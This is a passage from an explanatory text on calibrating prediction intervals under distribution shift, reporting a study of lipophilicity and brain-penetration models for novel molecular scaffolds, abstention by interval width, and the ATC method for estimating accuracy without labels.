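Engineers can estimate the ratio without labels by training a classifier to distinguish old inputs from new ones, but a poor estimate weakens the guarantee. Weighting also depends on the same assumptions about the two sources as in the clinic example. If the old data contain almost nothing like the new input, the new input's weight w(x) may be so large that the calibration examples' shares of the total never add up to 90%. With 99 calibration weights that add up to 99, this happens when w(x) is above 11. The interval then has no limits, which amounts to a refusal.

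### Familiar and new molecules

Srivastava and Kassetty tested how much the choice of calibration data matters in drug research, where chemists use models to decide which molecules to test in the lab. Their main task was to predict lipophilicity, or how readily a molecule dissolves in fat compared with water. The model combined many decision trees and took each molecule's chemical fragments as input.

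They grouped 4,200 molecules by scaffold, the core of rings and links that holds a molecule together. The model learned from molecules in the larger groups. The remaining 1,260 each had a scaffold that appeared nowhere else in the data. In each of 18 repeats, the researchers calibrated the same model twice, once on 441 held-out molecules from the familiar groups and once on 428 of the new molecules. They then tested both versions on the same 832 other new molecules, with a target of 90%:

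| Calibration molecules | Intervals containing the true value | Average width |
|---|---|---|
| Familiar scaffolds | 84.1% | 2.67 |
| New scaffolds | 90.4% | 3.08 |

The model and the test molecules were the same, so the six-point shortfall must come from the calibration data. The model was more accurate on familiar scaffolds, which made the scores smaller and Q too low. Calibrating on new scaffolds moved each end of every interval outwards by about 0.2 on average. Calibrating on familiar scaffolds also made the intervals too narrow at other targets. They contained the true value 90.5% of the time for a target of 95%, and 73.6% of the time for a target of 80%.

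The result was different for a second task, predicting whether a molecule enters the brain from the blood. For each molecule, the model returned a set containing one or both labels. When it was calibrated on familiar molecules, the sets contained the right label for 96.8% of new molecules, well above the target. Part of the excess came from a rule that every set must contain at least one label, but the figure was still 94.5% without that rule. A team that has only familiar molecules therefore can't tell in advance whether its intervals or sets will contain the right answer less often than the target or more often.

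The average on this task also hid a weaker result for the less common class, molecules that don't enter the brain. In a control test with no shift, the sets contained the right label for 93.0% of all molecules but for only 78.7% of that class. Calibrating each class separately largely corrects this. In the test calibrated on new scaffolds, it raised the figure for the less common class from about 87% to 94%, but also produced more sets with both labels.

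The successful calibration on new scaffolds needed laboratory results for 428 new molecules, which a team may not have when it starts on a new kind of chemistry. Srivastava and Kassetty also drew these molecules at random from the same collection as the test molecules, so the two sets were exchangeable by design. The next series a chemist designs may differ from both sets. Srivastava and Kassetty didn't test the exact weighted method, which might have corrected the shortfall without labels from new molecules.

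### Which molecules the system refuses

A wide interval seems a natural reason to abstain. But in this method, the width is

u(x) − l(x) + 2Q,

and Q is the same for every molecule. Calibration adds a constant, so the widest intervals before it are also the widest after it. In the lipophilicity experiment, refusing the widest 20% selected exactly the same molecules with and without calibration in all 18 repeats. A simplified form of weighting that keeps Q constant made no difference either. The exact weighted method could change the order, because its Q(x) varies from one molecule to the next.

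Srivastava and Kassetty found that interval width, the signal for refusing a molecule, was more strongly correlated with local label variance than with novelty. Local label variance was how much the true values varied among the ten most similar training molecules, and novelty was the distance from the most similar one. Width had a rank correlation of 0.31 with local label variance and 0.18 with novelty. When they held local label variance constant, the correlation with novelty fell to 0.07. On the brain task, where the signal was in effect the disagreement among three models, the corresponding correlations were 0.53 and 0.16.

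High local variance can come from noisy measurements or from small chemical changes that have large effects. Local variance also tends to be higher for novel molecules, whose nearest neighbours are less alike, so the analysis can't fully separate variance from novelty.

The signals found errors on both tasks, but less well for lipophilicity. There, about 41% of the molecules in the tenth with the widest intervals came from the quarter with the largest errors, compared with the 25% expected from refusing at random. On the brain task, the error rate in the refused tenth was almost five times the overall rate. The size of the lipophilicity errors was more closely related to novelty (0.22) than to local label variance (0.16), so interval width gave too little weight to novelty. Errors on the brain task were related to local variance (0.26) but hardly at all to novelty (0.04), so the signal's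 greater weight on local variance suited that task.

Srivastava and Kassetty then simulated a search for molecules with high lipophilicity, limited to 124 laboratory tests. They counted a molecule as a hit if its true lipophilicity would have been in the top fifth of the training data. When they chose the 124 molecules with the highest predictions, 61.5% were hits. When they first refused the 20% of molecules with the widest intervals and then chose the 124 with the highest predictions from the rest, 59.1% were hits, or about 73 instead of 76. The drop is small but unlikely to be chance, with a 95% interval from 1.5 to 3.5 percentage points.

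Abstention can make this search worse even when it lowers the average error. A molecule with a very high but uncertain prediction may be more likely to be a hit than its replacement. Across 20 combinations of test budget and refusal rate, refusing by width clearly hurt in 16 and clearly helped in none. Refusing the most novel molecules helped in three settings with small budgets and hurt in ten others. Srivastava and Kassetty treat the gains as a hypothesis because they made many comparisons.

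The study covers only two prediction tasks, one kind of model and one way of dividing the molecules. It estimated disagreement from only three models, and a larger ensemble or a neural network might detect novel molecules better. The result about interval width follows from algebra and applies whenever Q is constant, but the correlations and the lost hits could differ on other tasks.

### Estimating accuracy without labels

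If calibration may have failed, developers will want to know how accurate the model is on the new source before they pay for labels. Garg, Balakrishnan and colleagues (2022), in *Leveraging Unlabeled Data to Predict Out-of-Distribution Performance*, propose a method called average thresholded confidence (ATC). It uses a confidence signal s, such as top probability or negative entropy. On labelled data from the old source, developers find the value t for which

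share of inputs with s < t = share of wrong answers.

They then apply the same t to unlabelled inputs from the new source:

estimated error rate = share of new inputs with s < t.

If the model gets 100 of 1,000 old inputs wrong, the method sets t so that 100 of those 1,000 inputs fall below it. If 250 of 1,000 new inputs then fall below t, the estimated error rate is 25%. The method only matches the two counts, so the inputs below t need not be the ones the model gets wrong.

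Garg and colleagues tested ATC on image and text classifiers under several kinds of shift: artificial corruptions, re-collected datasets, new subgroups of known classes and shifts from real applications. Its estimates were two to four times as accurate as those of earlier methods. Some of those methods rely on confidence being well calibrated on the new data, which it often isn't.

ATC underestimates the error rate when errors become more common but confidence stays the same. In the earlier example with three signal values, one new source had the same distribution of values but twice the old error rate at each value. ATC would estimate the old error rate of 10%, while the true rate was 20%. ATC can also overestimate the error rate. At the source where each signal value kept its old error rate but most inputs had the lowest value, ATC would estimate 42% if it broke ties at random, while the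 true rate was 26%. Averaging the old error rates for the new inputs' signal values would give exactly 26%.

No method that lacks labels from the new source can avoid such failures in general. Garg and colleagues prove that unlabelled inputs determine the accuracy of an arbitrary classifier only if some assumption about the shift also determines how the labels depend on the inputs. Suppose a model diagnoses a disease whenever a photograph shows spots. At the old clinic, half of the patients have the disease, and spots appear in 80% of those with it and 40% of those without it. The model is wrong for 30% of patients. At a new clinic, 72% of the photographs show spots, for which there are two possible explanations:

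| What changed at the new clinic | Missed cases per 100 patients | False alarms per 100 patients | Error rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| The disease is more common, at 80% (label shift) | 16 | 8 | 24% |
| Spots are more common, but mean the same as before (covariate shift) | 7 | 24 | 31% |

The unlabelled photographs are the same in both cases, so any method that uses only those photographs must give the same error estimate for both, even though the true error rates differ.

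ATC is also a poor guide to whether an abstention threshold is safe. It estimates the error rate over all inputs, and the inputs it counts as errors would match the actual errors only if the model were right on every input above t. Taken literally, ATC would predict no errors for a system that answers only above t, even though that system would still give any wrong answers that scored above t.
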